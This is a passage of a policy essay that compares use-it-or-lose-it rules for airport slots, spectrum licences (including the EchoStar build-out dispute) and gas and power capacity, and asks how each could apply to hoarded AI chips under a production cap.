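The regulation mainly defines a new entrant as an airline that would have fewer than five slots at the airport that day, including those it is requesting. A return flight needs two slots, one to land and one to take off, so an airline loses this status once it wants more than two return flights a day. The regulation has further categories for airlines adding competition on routes with little service, but excludes any airline with more than 5 percent of the airport's slots that day. The worldwide guidelines raised their limit from fewer than five slots to fewer than seven, which allows a third return flight, according to *Overview WSG Strategic Review* from IATA, the airlines' trade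 association.

This helps a small airline start at an airport, but does much less to help it become a serious rival to the dominant carrier. It also works only if slots reach the pool. If incumbents pass the test on every series and the airport does not expand, the pool will be almost empty, and first call on half of it will get newcomers very few slots.

### Flights that keep a slot

An airline short of passengers can meet the usage requirement in several ways. The most notorious is to run ghost flights, which are nearly or completely empty. A subtler way is to use smaller aircraft and spread the same number of passengers over more flights. Kösters and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which incumbents flew small, poorly filled planes rather than lose slots.

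Airlines can also keep slots by letting a partner use them. Under the EU regulation, airlines in a joint operation may use each other's slots if the holder's airline code stays on the flight, and the slots remain with the holder when the arrangement ends. By contrast, after an ordinary transfer in the Netherlands, the slot coordinator, ACNL, gives the following year's right to the airline that operated the series, unless ACNL and both airlines agree otherwise. In effect, an airline can lease out slots it doesn't need and get them back, which protects the incumbent's position but lets another airline use the capacity.

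Coordinators have some power over airlines that pass the usage count in bad faith, but using it requires a slower inquiry into intent. IATA's *Slot Utilization, Monitoring and On-Time Performance* describes a separate monitoring process, which might start when an airline repeatedly uses a different type of aircraft from the one it declared. The coordinator must hear the airline's explanation before deciding that the misuse was intentional or repeated, and can then withdraw the historic right.

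### The pandemic waivers

The rule works badly when demand collapses, because airlines must choose between flying empty planes and losing slots they will want later. European air traffic fell by up to 68 percent in spring 2020. The EU responded by treating slots as used whether or not airlines flew them, and later limited this relief to airlines that returned their unused slots for others to use. It brought the use requirement back in stages.

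| Season | Share an airline had to use |
|---|---|
| Summer 2020 and winter 2020/21 | None |
| Summer 2021 and winter 2021/22 | 50% |
| Summer 2022 | 64% |
| From 30 October 2022, as the European Commission proposed | 80% |

The return to 80 percent came with new exceptions for pandemics, natural disasters and political turmoil, according to Air Freight News' *EU adjusts airline slot rules to help cope with disruptions*.

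In December 2021, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, complained that the group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter, about 120 a day, just to keep its slots, even though the EU had already cut the share of slots an airline had to use to 50 percent. Hetzner (2022), in *Airlines square off with the EU and one another*, reports that Commission officials rejected the claim, pointing out that traffic in early January was at 77 percent of its 2019 level and that airlines could ask to be excused where governments had restricted travel. Lufthansa replied that this procedure was slow and that cancelling short flights into its hubs would upset passengers connecting to long ones.

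Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, accused Lufthansa of "crying crocodile tears about the environment" while using slots to block competition. He suggested that Lufthansa sell the seats cheaply. Ryanair had its own interest in the dispute, because it was expanding and wanted any good slots that came free.

Lufthansa's figure is an estimate by a company lobbying for a looser rule, and the flights it called "unnecessary" may still have carried passengers. Its point about connecting passengers also suggests that some of these flights served a purpose other than keeping slots. Still, the logic is sound, because an airline with weak demand would be foolish to give up a valuable series of slots to avoid a few unprofitable flights.

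Britain loosened its rule again in 2026, after conflict in the Middle East restricted airspace and raised fuel costs. Airlines could return up to 5 percent of their summer slots and 10 percent of their winter slots, according to ACL's *UK alleviation related to fuel related issues* (2026). The target stayed at 80 percent, but ACL (2026) counts these returned slots as operated. An airline that spread its winter returns evenly could therefore keep every series while flying only about 70 percent of its slots.

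The law firm Burges Salmon's *Airport slot alleviation returns* notes that the European Commission had so far declined to do the same. ACI EUROPE (2026), which represents European airports, called the waiver a "carte blanche" to cut services, since nobody had shown there was a fuel shortage. It added that if other airlines were willing to fly the returned slots, there was clearly demand for them. The argument is a good one, although airports have a financial interest in making it because they lose passenger revenue when airlines cancel flights.

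### What economic models predict

In a 2010 model by Sieg, a use-it-or-lose-it rule benefits the airport, reduces the airline's profit and makes society as a whole worse off. Sheng, Li and Fu (2019) extended the model by letting the airline choose its flight frequency and plane size. They assume that passengers value frequent flights and that the airline must use a set share of its slots. When the rule forces the airline to fly more often than it wants, it uses smaller planes but carries more passengers in total.

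Kösters and colleagues add a choice between short-haul and long-haul routes. Their airline is a monopolist that holds all the slots at its hub. On each route, the fare it can charge is

fare = ω + γf − bq

where ω is passengers' basic willingness to pay, f is the number of flights, q is the number of passengers, γ is the value of more frequent service and b is the amount by which each extra passenger lowers the fare. The airline pays the airport a fee τ per passenger, plus a cost of kf² for coordinating flights, so each added flight costs more than the last. Both ω and k are higher for long-haul. With M slots and a required share of θ, the airline must operate at least θM flights.

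In an example with made-up numbers (ω of 300 and 600, k of 500 and 800, γ and τ of 10, b of 0.101), the airline would operate about 55 flights without a usage rule. If it has 80 slots and must use 80 percent of them, it must operate 64.

| | No rule | At least 64 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haul flights | 28 | 35 |
| Long-haul flights | 26 | 29 |
| Seats per short-haul plane | 100 | 91 |
| Seats per long-haul plane | 160 | 149 |

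Most of the extra flights are short-haul because they are cheaper to add. The airline's profit falls by less than 1 percent, while passengers gain more than ten times what it loses. A monopolist offers too few flights, so forcing it to offer more can raise welfare. With these numbers, the rule would reduce welfare only if it required about four times as many flights as the airline wanted.

Kösters and colleagues rightly advise caution about the welfare result. In the model, no other airline is waiting for the slots, so it omits the harm to competition that the rule is supposed to prevent. The model also assumes that every plane is full, so it can't include ghost flights. The welfare total counts gains and losses for the airline, its passengers and the airport, but not climate damage.

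Kösters and colleagues, who consider emissions separately, conclude that the EU's emissions trading scheme prevents almost all the climate damage from flights made to keep slots. The scheme covers most flights within Europe. It limits total emissions and requires airlines to surrender an allowance for each tonne, so an extra flight uses allowances that someone else would have used. This holds only if the limit constrains emissions. That was less certain during the pandemic, when airlines had spare allowances, although they could save them for later.

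The global scheme, CORSIA, does much less because it covers only international flights, and only emissions above a baseline. Slot-keeping flights in large countries are mostly domestic. In the United States and China, domestic flights make up more than 90 percent of departures.

### Evidence of hoarding and turnover

In *Do carriers abuse the slot system to inhibit airport capacity usage?*, Fukui (2012) looked for slot hoarding in data on US domestic routes. Using regressions, Fukui found "potential evidence" of it at New York's LaGuardia and Chicago's O'Hare. Fukui also suspected hoarding on the shorter routes at Washington National and New York's Kennedy, which fits the later prediction by Kösters and colleagues. Airlines with more slots also tended to use smaller planes. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office similarly found more frequent flights and smaller, emptier planes at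 slot-controlled airports.

These patterns suggest intent but don't prove it. Business travellers like frequent flights, and an airline might serve them with small planes even if it had no slots to protect. Kösters and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on what share of flights exist only to save slots, or on whether such flights are common outside a crisis.

It is also hard to tell how many slots change hands. According to ACI, coordinators do not identify slot series consistently, which makes it hard to compare airports or track how airlines use their slots over time. ACI wants airlines to disclose any transfer that involves money or a reciprocal favour.

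The legal ways to transfer slots favour airlines that already have them. The European Union regulation lets an airline move slots to another company in its own group, acquire them by taking over another airline, or exchange them one for one. A newcomer has no slots to exchange. It could get a slot at an unpopular time from the pool, but an incumbent would have to agree to swap it for a better one, perhaps with a payment to make up the difference.

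Ryanair picked up slots in Italy, but only after the incumbent, Alitalia, went bankrupt. There is no comparable evidence that the 80/20 rule has often moved slots to a newcomer from a healthy incumbent that under-used them.

### Historic rights, auctions and reform

Airlines defend historic rights mainly by arguing that they provide stability. A flight between two congested airports needs a slot at each, and airlines buy planes they expect to fly for many years. IATA's *Future Airport Slot Policy and the Airline Industry* (2024) warns that investment would dry up if airlines couldn't be certain where and for how long they could operate. IATA opposes auctions but supports trading between airlines, which would let existing holders keep the sale proceeds.

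The warning is probably exaggerated, since companies in other industries make long-term investments based on leases. But the coordination problem is real, because an airline that won a morning departure slot in Frankfurt and lost the matching arrival slot in London would have bought a nearly useless slot.

AviAlliance, an airport investor, argues that historic rights create barriers to competition and wants Europe to adopt slot auctions or trading. An auction would make the incumbent pay for a slot it hardly needs and give a newcomer a chance at popular times as well as leftover ones. But a dominant airline may value a slot partly because holding it keeps a rival out, so it could still outbid a newcomer that would use the slot better. An AI developer that withholds chips from a rival has the same motive.

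ACI would keep the administrative system but add to the 80 percent test, which it considers insufficient at permanently congested airports because an airline can retain slots indefinitely just by meeting it. Airports would also periodically review whether historic series still used capacity efficiently, under criteria published in advance. ACI says these reviews would not assess individual airlines' routes or strategies. It is hard to see how they would then identify a wasteful series, except by a measure such as the number of seats.

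Legislators have not yet gone that far. The European Commission began consulting in August 2025 on whether the slot rules still work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU wants feedback on airport-service rules* (2025). In Britain, a minister told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that a pending civil aviation bill would allow more flexibility on slot reform, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements) Regulations 2026* (2026).

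### Applying the rule to chips

The 80/20 rule would be weaker for chips because filler work is cheap. An airline that flies empty planes to keep its slots has to pay for fuel, crew and airport charges, and people notice. With electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, a company that keeps 10,000 H100-class chips busy 60 percent of the time could reach 80 percent by running filler for about $160 an hour in electricity, plus some wear on the hardware. At a rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the original 40 percent idle time is worth $20,000 an hour.

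Filler computing also has no side benefits, whereas in the airline model passengers gain when a reluctant monopolist adds a flight. A use-it-or-lose-it rule for chips would do some good if it pushed holders into useful work of low value, such as a cheap chat service, but it gives them no particular reason to choose that over filler.

Idle chips, unlike unused slots, can also be worth keeping as spares. An airline cannot save Tuesday's eight o'clock slot for a busier week. An idle hour on a chip is lost too, but the chip is still there, and under a production cap it may be the only available replacement when another one fails. A rule that takes the idle chip away, or makes its owner wear it out on unneeded work, destroys that reserve.

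Airlines receive slots as permissions, and the EU regulation rules out compensation claims when EU law restricts or removes their historic rights. Chip owners, however, bought their machines, so taking the machines would raise questions of property law that slot coordinators rarely face.

Some details of the slot system would still be useful, such as ACNL's refusal to let airlines average across series. With an 80 percent test across a whole fleet, a company with a million chips could legally leave 200,000 idle, nearly as many as SpaceX has in Colossus 1. A regulator would need to test separate blocks of chips and prevent owners from moving the same work around to make each block pass in turn. But it should probably avoid the all-or-nothing penalty. An owner that missed the target by three percentage points would have much less reason to run filler if it would lose only a small part of the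 block.

Compute rules that gave priority to new entrants would need to define them differently. A limit equivalent to two return flights a day would help small firms but exclude a company that needed 10,000 linked chips to challenge a frontier developer.

The most promising precedent is a temporary measure from 2021 that let an airline return complete series of slots before the summer season began, for up to half of its slots at an airport. The coordinator could lend a returned series to another airline for that summer, and the original holder got it back in 2022 even though it had not used it. A similar rule for chips would suit owners who hoard them for fear of not getting them back. But returning chips would be voluntary, so an owner who wanted to keep them from a rival would not do it.

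## Losing a right by missing a deadline: spectrum licences

A spectrum licence lets its holder transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area. Telecoms regulators usually check a mobile licence only at one or two deadlines, often years apart, whereas airport slot coordinators count use every season. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions many of these licences and attaches build-out obligations, which require the holder to have a working network by a set date. Chips that have arrived but have no power pose a similar problem, because the owner has paid for a scarce asset and isn't yet using it.

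### How a build-out obligation works

Under the rules for the 600 MHz band, which are typical, the holder must offer reliable service to at least 40 percent of the people in each licence area within six years of getting the licence, and to at least 75 percent within twelve years. If it misses the interim milestone, its final deadline comes earlier. If it misses the final one, the licence ends automatically and the holder can never regain it, as the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on a large sale of these licences explains.

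Milestones based on population favour towns. Suppose 80 percent of the people in a licence area live in a city that covers 5 percent of the land. A network that covers only the city would pass the 75 percent test. Rural carriers have asked for milestones based on land area, but the FCC considers population a clearer measure that still promotes efficient construction.

Some American licences in the 700 MHz band have milder penalties. A holder that misses the interim milestone loses two years of its licence term, and one that misses the final milestone keeps the areas it serves and loses the rest. A regulator can take back the unserved areas without cutting off any customers, but these are often the areas that nobody was keen to serve.

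A separate rule ends a licence if service stops for 180 days in a row after the build-out deadline. A mobile operator can easily avoid this by serving just one subscriber who has no connection with the company.

### Thin networks and extended deadlines

A coverage test counts the people who could get a signal, whether or not they use it. A licence holder can therefore gain from building a network that has almost no customers and provides the public with very little service. If the licence would sell for $1 billion, and the smallest network that passes the test would lose $200 million, the holder is $800 million better off building the network than losing the licence.

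Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a network meets its licence requirements. In 2025 the consulting firm Spectrum Financial Partners told the FCC that the licence holder EchoStar was meeting its duties in some bands by pairing them with 600 MHz frequencies, and was using unusually generous assumptions about signal strength. The firm did not allege a breach, according to Communications Daily's *EchoStar Finds Allies and Faces New Questions in Twin FCC Probes*.

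When holders miss deadlines, regulators usually give them more time. Spiwak writes in *The Curious Case of Brendan Carr Versus EchoStar* that the FCC's staff have granted such extensions hundreds of times. Haas writes in *Weekly Wrap*, a column for the spectrum news service PolicyTracker, that Germany's regulator accused a new operator, 1&1, of missing its targets in 2023 and had done nothing about it two years later.

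This leniency can bring service sooner. Suppose a holder reaches its deadline with a network two years from completion. If the regulator took the licence back, it might need six years to hold a new auction and wait for the winner to build, so an extension would bring service four years sooner. But the same reasoning will apply at the next deadline, and a holder that knows this has little reason to hurry. The main benefit of refusing an extension is that other holders would then take their own deadlines seriously.

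Haas also points out that it is often unclear whether another company would use the spectrum better. That is a fair argument for granting one extension, but a poor one for granting a long series of extensions.

### EchoStar, from 2019 to the threat of 2025

EchoStar is an American satellite and television company. Its chairman, Charlie Ergen, began buying spectrum in 2008, much of it in the name of Dish Network, now an EchoStar subsidiary. By the late 2010s Dish held a great deal of spectrum but had no mobile network.

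In 2019 two of the four national mobile operators, T-Mobile and Sprint, wanted to merge. To preserve competition, the government arranged for Dish to buy Sprint's prepaid business, Boost Mobile, and become the fourth operator. Dish promised a 5G network that would reach 70 percent of the population, and agreed not to sell its 600 MHz licences for six years without the FCC's approval. In 2020 the FCC wrote these promises into the licences. According to Spiwak, the FCC confirmed in September 2023 that Dish had reached 70 percent.

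In September 2024 EchoStar asked for more time on other milestones, many of them due in mid-2025. The FCC's wireless bureau agreed three days later, without asking for public comment, and moved the deadlines to June 2028. In return, EchoStar had to cover 80 percent of the population, deploy 24,000 sites and finish earlier on hundreds of other licences. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, called the approval the worst abuse of process he had seen in twelve years at the agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar's 2 GHz Spectrum Rights* (2025).

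SpaceX wanted some of the same frequencies for its satellites. In the spring of 2025 it told the FCC that EchoStar had left up to 99 percent of one band idle, and that this should count against EchoStar even if it had met its obligations. On 9 May Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, wrote to Ergen that he was reopening the 2024 extension.

EchoStar replied that it had met or exceeded every commitment. *Communications Daily* reported that the company also told the FCC it could not sensibly invest more in a network while the agency was threatening to take the licences. At the end of May, EchoStar skipped an interest payment of about $326 million, and within a week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was considering bankruptcy.

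Spiwak, who runs a free-market research centre, accepts that the FCC must be able to reclaim unused spectrum, and says the whole system depends on this power. But he objects that EchoStar had made a deal with the FCC and spent money relying on it. If a new chairman can reopen such a deal, he argues, companies will invest less or demand a higher return for the risk. He also thought the threat could be self-fulfilling, because lenders would charge EchoStar more, leaving it less able to build.

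He was largely right about the second point, although EchoStar was already heavily in debt before the letter arrived. The first point is harder to judge, because holders need to know which deadline applies, but a regulator that always honours hasty extensions encourages them to seek such extensions.

### The sales and the end of the network

On 26 August 2025 EchoStar announced that it would sell its 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz licences to AT&T for about $23 billion. In September it agreed to sell other frequencies to SpaceX for about $17 billion. On 8 September Carr dropped the inquiry and wrote that EchoStar had satisfied its build-out obligations, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Ends EchoStar Probe in Light of AT&T, SpaceX Airwave Sales* (2025). So the FCC never found a breach. EchoStar and SpaceX enlarged their deal that November, bringing the two sales to $42.6 billion.

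The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. T-Mobile had asked it to cancel the 600 MHz licences that EchoStar had not built out, to prevent "unjust enrichment". The FCC refused because its rules allow a holder to sell licences it has not built out, and these were still active. It then gave both buyers new deadlines. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the SpaceX sale sets out the deadlines for the satellite service.

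| | Interim milestone | Final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 600 MHz rule | 40% of each area's population, 6 years after the licence began | 75%, 12 years after it began |
| AT&T's 600 MHz licences | 40% of each area's population, 5 years after the sale closed | 75%, 10 years after it closed |
| SpaceX's licences | Outdoor service across 90% of each area, for 70% of the time by November 2029 and 80% by November 2031 | For 90% of the time, with a stronger signal, by November 2036 |

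AT&T must also reach 40 percent of the combined population of its 600 MHz licence areas within three years, and 75 percent within five. These terms are stricter than the ones it proposed. But the sale closed in July 2026, so AT&T has until 2036 to finish areas where EchoStar's deadline had mostly been June 2025.

The FCC waived SpaceX's duty to build the ground network that the licences had required, because it would interfere with satellites using the same frequencies in the same place. SpaceX must instead meet standards for signal quality and data speed, and submit measurements or customer data to prove it. This is a better test than a coverage map because it is harder to pass with a token network.

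EchoStar did not keep the fourth network running. It planned to switch off its radio equipment and serve Boost customers through AT&T's network. Most of them already used AT&T's or T-Mobile's network, which suggests that EchoStar's own had carried little traffic. Fierce Network's *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge ended EchoStar's legal duty to run a network, at the request of the Justice Department, which had concluded that the company could no longer continue as a network operator.

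EchoStar's subsidiary Dish Wireless and related companies spent more than $13 billion on the network between 2020 and 2025, according to an FCC *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). From September 2025, Dish Wireless told thousands of contractors and landlords that it no longer had to honour their contracts. More than 200 lawsuits followed, and Dish Wireless filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026. It had been telling its partners that FCC pressure forced the spectrum sale, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026).

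Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) puts the unpaid tower contracts at more than $9 billion. The FCC required EchoStar to put $2.4 billion into a fund for suppliers as a condition of the sales. The trustee pays claims of up to $100,000 first, and companies claiming lost future rent must wait five years for whatever is left. In July the FCC had to change the fund's terms after EchoStar's bankruptcy papers raised the possibility of an $8.8 billion claim on the fund, based on a loan between two EchoStar subsidiaries.

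By December, Dish had reached settlements worth $824 million, but none with Crown Castle, the tower company with the largest claim (Neenan, 2026, *Dish Reaches Settlements with Former Business Partners for $824 Million*). Neenan (2026) reported in October, in *Tower Companies Own Thousands of Abandoned Dish Radios*, that thousands of radios Dish abandoned now belong to the owners of the towers they hang on.

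### Who gained from the threat

The threat did move some spectrum into use quickly. AT&T leased the 3.45 GHz frequencies while it waited for approval to buy them, announced in November 2025 that it was using them, and had deployed them at nearly 23,000 cell sites by May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *FCC Clears EchoStar Spectrum Sales to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026). The applicants had described that spectrum as unused.

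The gain is much less certain in the other bands. AT&T had no 600 MHz equipment in its network and needs years to add it. EchoStar was shutting down the equipment that did use the band, so the FCC had to suspend the 180-day rule to stop the licences from lapsing. For a while, a policy meant to put idle spectrum to use probably left some of these frequencies less used than before.

EchoStar kept the scarcity value of its licences. If the FCC had cancelled and re-auctioned them, the government would have received the proceeds. Haas estimates that EchoStar made about $10 billion on the AT&T sale alone. That is less than the cost of the network, so the venture may have been less profitable than the sale prices suggest. However, EchoStar also made money from SpaceX and left many suppliers unpaid.

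The buyers were already large companies. After the sale, AT&T held at least a third of the most useful low-frequency spectrum in local markets with about 65 percent of the US population. The FCC saw little danger to competition because Verizon and T-Mobile also held plenty of this spectrum, and it declined to make AT&T transfer some licences to rural carriers. SpaceX may eventually compete with all three, but the number of companies building national ground networks fell from four to three, which the 2019 commitments were supposed to prevent.

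SpaceX's part in the case should also worry anyone designing a similar rule. SpaceX complained that a competitor was wasting spectrum, the regulator threatened the competitor, and SpaceX then bought much of that spectrum. The complaint may well have been justified, but rivals would have less to gain from lobbying under a rule with fixed deadlines and automatic consequences than under one that depends on a chairman deciding to write a letter.

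### Letting others in until the holder builds

A regulator can also let the holder keep the licence but allow others to use the frequencies until the holder needs them. The United States does this in the 3.5 GHz band, known as the Citizens Broadband Radio Service. Navy radar and other older users have first priority. Companies with priority licences, which the FCC auctioned county by county in 2020 for a total of about $4.6 billion, come second. Anyone else with approved equipment can use vacant channels without paying, including those that a priority holder has bought but not yet started using.

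Automated databases manage this sharing. A guest's base station requests a channel from a database and receives permission to transmit. When a priority holder starts up its own station nearby, the database moves the guest to another channel, if there is one. Nobody has to judge whether the holder had a good excuse for its delay, and the holder has no reason to build a minimal network unless it wants to block guests.

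The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages the federal government's spectrum, reported that the number of active base stations more than doubled between April 2021 and January 2023, and that about four in five were using only the free tier by the end of that period. However, the FCC never sells priority rights to 80 of the band's 150 megahertz, so many of those stations may have been on channels with no priority holder. The figures show strong demand for free spectrum, but they don't measure how much idle licensed spectrum the sharing rule released.

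Guests also must accept that they may be moved at any time, which suits a warehouse network or a rural internet provider with flexible equipment better than a company planning a national service. Some uses can't share at all, such as satellites and ground stations that need the same frequency in the same town.

Licence holders sometimes share spectrum voluntarily. The Rural Wireless Association defended EchoStar in 2025 partly because it had leased spectrum to small carriers in places where it had not deployed 5G. AT&T's interim lease was much larger, and AT&T put the spectrum to use very quickly. Temporary access is worth most to a company that, like AT&T, already has everything else it needs, in this case masts, customers and a network on neighbouring frequencies.

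### A milestone for chips without power

The nearest equivalent to a spectrum licence deadline would be a deadline for switching chips on. A frequency is as useful after ten idle years as when it was auctioned, but a chip may be nearly obsolete by then. Deadlines for chips should therefore be set in months, and extending them would harm the public more than extending a spectrum deadline does.

The milestone could be the share of a batch that is installed, powered and able to complete a standard test job. The deadline should be counted from the date the manufacturer finishes the chips. If it were counted from delivery, a buyer without enough electricity to run the chips could postpone it by leaving them in the manufacturer's warehouse. Each batch would need its own test, as with airport slots.

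Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips and must have 40 percent running after six months and 90 percent after twelve. At the final deadline only 7,000 are running, 2,000 fewer than required. The regulator could make the company lease out 2,000 chips and leave the other 8,000 alone, much as the milder 700 MHz rule lets a holder keep the areas it serves. This threat is more credible than a threat to confiscate all 10,000. The FCC's main penalty could have destroyed EchoStar, which helps to explain why the agency went so long without using it.

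This milestone would be easy to check, but a company could meet it and then leave the whole batch idle, much as a spectrum licensee can meet a deadline by building a thin network. The deadline would only address hardware that is never switched on, like the racks Amazon was storing in 2026.

The hardest case is a company waiting for a grid connection, which may be two years from getting power through no fault of its own because the utility is late. Taking its chips permanently would be unfair and would discourage companies from building new data centres. But excusing every company that is waiting for power would let some hoard chips by joining a long queue. A regulator could require a signed connection agreement, a substantial deposit and construction that is on schedule, then extend the deadline to the expected connection date.

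The regulator could keep the chips in use during the extension by requiring the owner to lease them to somebody with spare power, with a guaranteed return date. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the length of the wait. If moving and installing the racks takes two months each way, an 18-month delay leaves 14 months of use, and a four-month delay leaves none. Over 14 months, 10,000 chips leased at $5 per chip-hour would earn about $510 million, before the costs of transport, electricity and hosting.

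A swap would avoid having to ship the racks back. The waiting company would give up its racks now and receive an equal number of new chips once it had power. Because the government would already be controlling output under a production cap, it could reserve part of a later month's production for the company, which could not be sure of getting the chips in an ordinary shortage. The new chips would probably be more recent models than the ones it gave away, which might persuade a reluctant owner to agree.

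As in the 3.5 GHz band, either arrangement would let someone other than the owner use the asset in the meantime. But few newcomers have the spare power to run the chips, so the users would mostly be big cloud companies. Without a limit on who could take the chips, idle capacity could move quickly from one large holder to another, as happened with EchoStar.

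## Lending out unused capacity: gas pipelines and power lines

Gas and electricity regulators mostly use a milder penalty than the permanent loss of rights that airlines and spectrum holders face. A capacity holder keeps its long-term right, but any capacity it does not claim for a given day goes to someone else for that day. The holder gives up little, because unused capacity, like an airport slot, cannot be saved for later.

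During an inquiry into energy markets in 2005, the European Commission named the hoarding of capacity on pipelines, gas storage and cross-border power lines as a possible subject for competition cases, according to a briefing carried by Mondo Visione. The Commission's *Commission energy sector inquiry confirms serious competition problems* (2007) attributed unequal access partly to companies that both sold energy and owned the infrastructure. An AI developer that owns its data centres is in a similar position.

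### Booking a pipeline and declaring its use

A shipper is a company that sends gas through a pipeline. Shippers in the United States choose between two main kinds of service, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A firm shipper pays a reservation charge for the capacity it books, even if that capacity goes unused, plus a usage charge for the gas it sends. An interruptible shipper pays only for the gas it sends, but the pipeline operator can cut off its service when higher-priority customers need the space.

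Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/459* (2017), gas shippers in the EU book pipeline capacity at borders through auctions for a year, a quarter, a month, a day or the rest of the current day. The day before the gas flows, a shipper submits a nomination, which tells the network operator how much of its booking it will use. A later change is called a renomination. A shipper with room for 100 units might nominate 70, then renominate 85 when the forecast turns colder.

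### The European release rules

If shippers could renominate freely, the operator could not promise the other 30 units to anyone. The current EU gas regulation, published on EUR-Lex, therefore limits renominations at border points where demand for capacity has exceeded supply. A shipper can normally raise its use to at most 90 percent of its booking, or cut it to no less than 10 percent. If it initially nominated more than 80 percent, it can claim back only half of the capacity it left unused.

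| Nominated, out of 100 booked | Most the shipper can still claim | Certain to be free for others |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 70 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The rule guarantees other shippers at most a tenth of a booking, even if the holder plans to send no gas. They can use the rest only on an interruptible basis. Shippers with less than 10 percent of the capacity at a border point are exempt, so most newcomers keep flexibility they may badly need.

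A shipper could evade the rule by nominating 100 units, leaving nothing for others, and then cutting its use to 10 on the day. If a shipper does this systematically to get around the limits, the regulation treats it as grounds for taking the capacity away. Intent is hard to prove, but operators must keep nomination records for at least five years, so a regulator can see the pattern.

The other main ground for withdrawal is long under-use. A shipper with a contract of more than a year can lose capacity if, without a good reason, it uses less than 80 percent on average in both the summer and the winter half-year. A shipper that averages 40 percent in summer and 85 percent in winter therefore keeps its capacity. A shipper is also protected if it has offered its spare capacity to others on reasonable terms, a defence that the airport rule lacks. The operator withdraws capacity only if somebody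 else has asked for it, and the shipper keeps paying until somebody takes it.

Shippers can also surrender capacity voluntarily, unless they booked it for a day or less. They remain liable for the charges until the operator resells it, and the operator sells its own spare capacity first.

Finally, operators can oversubscribe a pipeline, selling more firm capacity than it can carry because some shippers will probably not use theirs. If too many do, the operator buys capacity back from those willing to sell. Oversubscription needs no declaration or penalty. The operator and its customers share the profits and losses.

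### How much capacity the rules released

ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, publishes how much capacity each method has released. The figures below come from its *Congestion in EU gas markets* (2026). They are in thousands of gigawatt-hours per day and appear to be added up over each year.

| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary surrender | 361 | 542 | 548 | 848 | 716 |
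| Oversubscription | 515 | 662 | 772 | 524 | 339 |
| Day-ahead release | 142 | 167 | 100 | 46 | 33 |
| Withdrawal after long under-use | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 182 | 0 |

Day-ahead release supplied about 14 percent of the total in 2021 and 3 percent in 2025. Withdrawal supplied almost nothing except in 2024. The 2024 figure may reflect a few very large contracts or an error in the data, which ACER uses largely as it receives them from network operators and booking platforms.

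The threat of withdrawal may have persuaded some shippers to surrender capacity, so the penalties could matter more than the table suggests. But bookings fell by about a third between 2021 and 2025, and a simpler explanation is that shippers wanted to stop paying for contracts they no longer needed. Developers that rent their chips have the same motive to give up what they don't use, unlike owners that have already paid for theirs.

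Resale helped less when pipeline capacity was scarcer. In 2021, shippers requested 381 gigawatt-hours per day of capacity without success. Trades between shippers and sales of interruptible capacity at congested points came to about 304 gigawatt-hours per day, and ACER considered the gap small. In 2022, as Russian supplies collapsed, unsuccessful requests rose to more than 39,000, while the same two sources supplied about 6,300. A cap on AI chips would create a shortage more like the one in 2022.

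The number of congested points fell from 50 in 2022 to 24 in 2025, although the legal definition changed during that period. ACER attributes the easing largely to lower demand and to new pipelines and gas terminals, neither of which is likely to have an equivalent under a production cap. Many old long-term contracts also expired or ended early after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to ACER's *Capacity use and booking trends in European natural gas markets*, and shippers now book other routes at auction. Chip ownership has no such expiry date, so an incumbent keeps its chips until they wear out.

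It is unclear whether newcomers got much of the released capacity, because ACER records how much was released but not who took it. Operators offer this capacity in the ordinary auctions, where newcomers have no priority. Eurogas (2026), which represents gas companies, welcomed plans for more short-term bookings in August but asked national regulators for "robust enforcement" to ensure the changes free capacity in practice.

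### Resale by the holder in the United States

American shippers that hold pipeline capacity decide whether to release it. FERC created the system in Order 636 of 1992, and eCFR's *Release of firm capacity on interstate pipelines* gives the current rules. The holder tells the pipeline company how much it will release, for how long and on what terms. The company posts the offer on its website and gives the capacity to the highest bidder who accepts the terms. The new user contracts with the pipeline company and pays it, and the company credits the payment against the holder's reservation charge.

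Releases of 31 days or less can skip the bidding, but the holder must then wait 28 days before skipping it again for the same customer. FERC also bans "tying", in which a holder releases capacity only to customers who buy something else from it. A chip rule would need a similar ban, or a cloud company might offer its idle chips only to startups that agreed to use its other services.

FERC forbade private transfers of pipeline capacity, so every release goes through the pipeline company, which must post details of the new contract. For years FERC also capped the resale price at the pipeline's own maximum rate because, as it later recalled, when it set up the system it lacked adequate evidence that the resale market was competitive. It has since removed the cap for releases of a year or less.

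This system works well when a holder wants to earn money from its unused capacity. It does not stop a holder from refusing to release capacity to a rival, although the pipeline company can still sell the unused space as interruptible service. The system also does not guarantee supply in an emergency. Some gas-fired power stations could not buy gas during the winter storms of 2021 and 2022, and an industry forum suggested that they arrange in advance to buy gas and pipeline capacity from other shippers.

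### Paying holders for unused power lines

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1719* (2016) sets a use-it-or-sell-it rule for cross-border electricity in Europe. A company that buys a physical transmission right can send power from one price zone to another. If it doesn't declare that it will use the right, the capacity automatically goes into the day-ahead market, and the grid operators pay the company. The payment is normally the difference between the two zones' prices, or zero if power is cheaper at the destination.

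Suppose a company has the right to send 100 megawatts from a country where power costs €50 per megawatt-hour to one where it costs €70. It declares that it will use 60 megawatts and receives €20 for each of the other 40, or €800 for the hour. Buying power at €50 and selling it at €70 would also have made €800 on those 40 megawatts, so the company has no financial reason to hold on to them.

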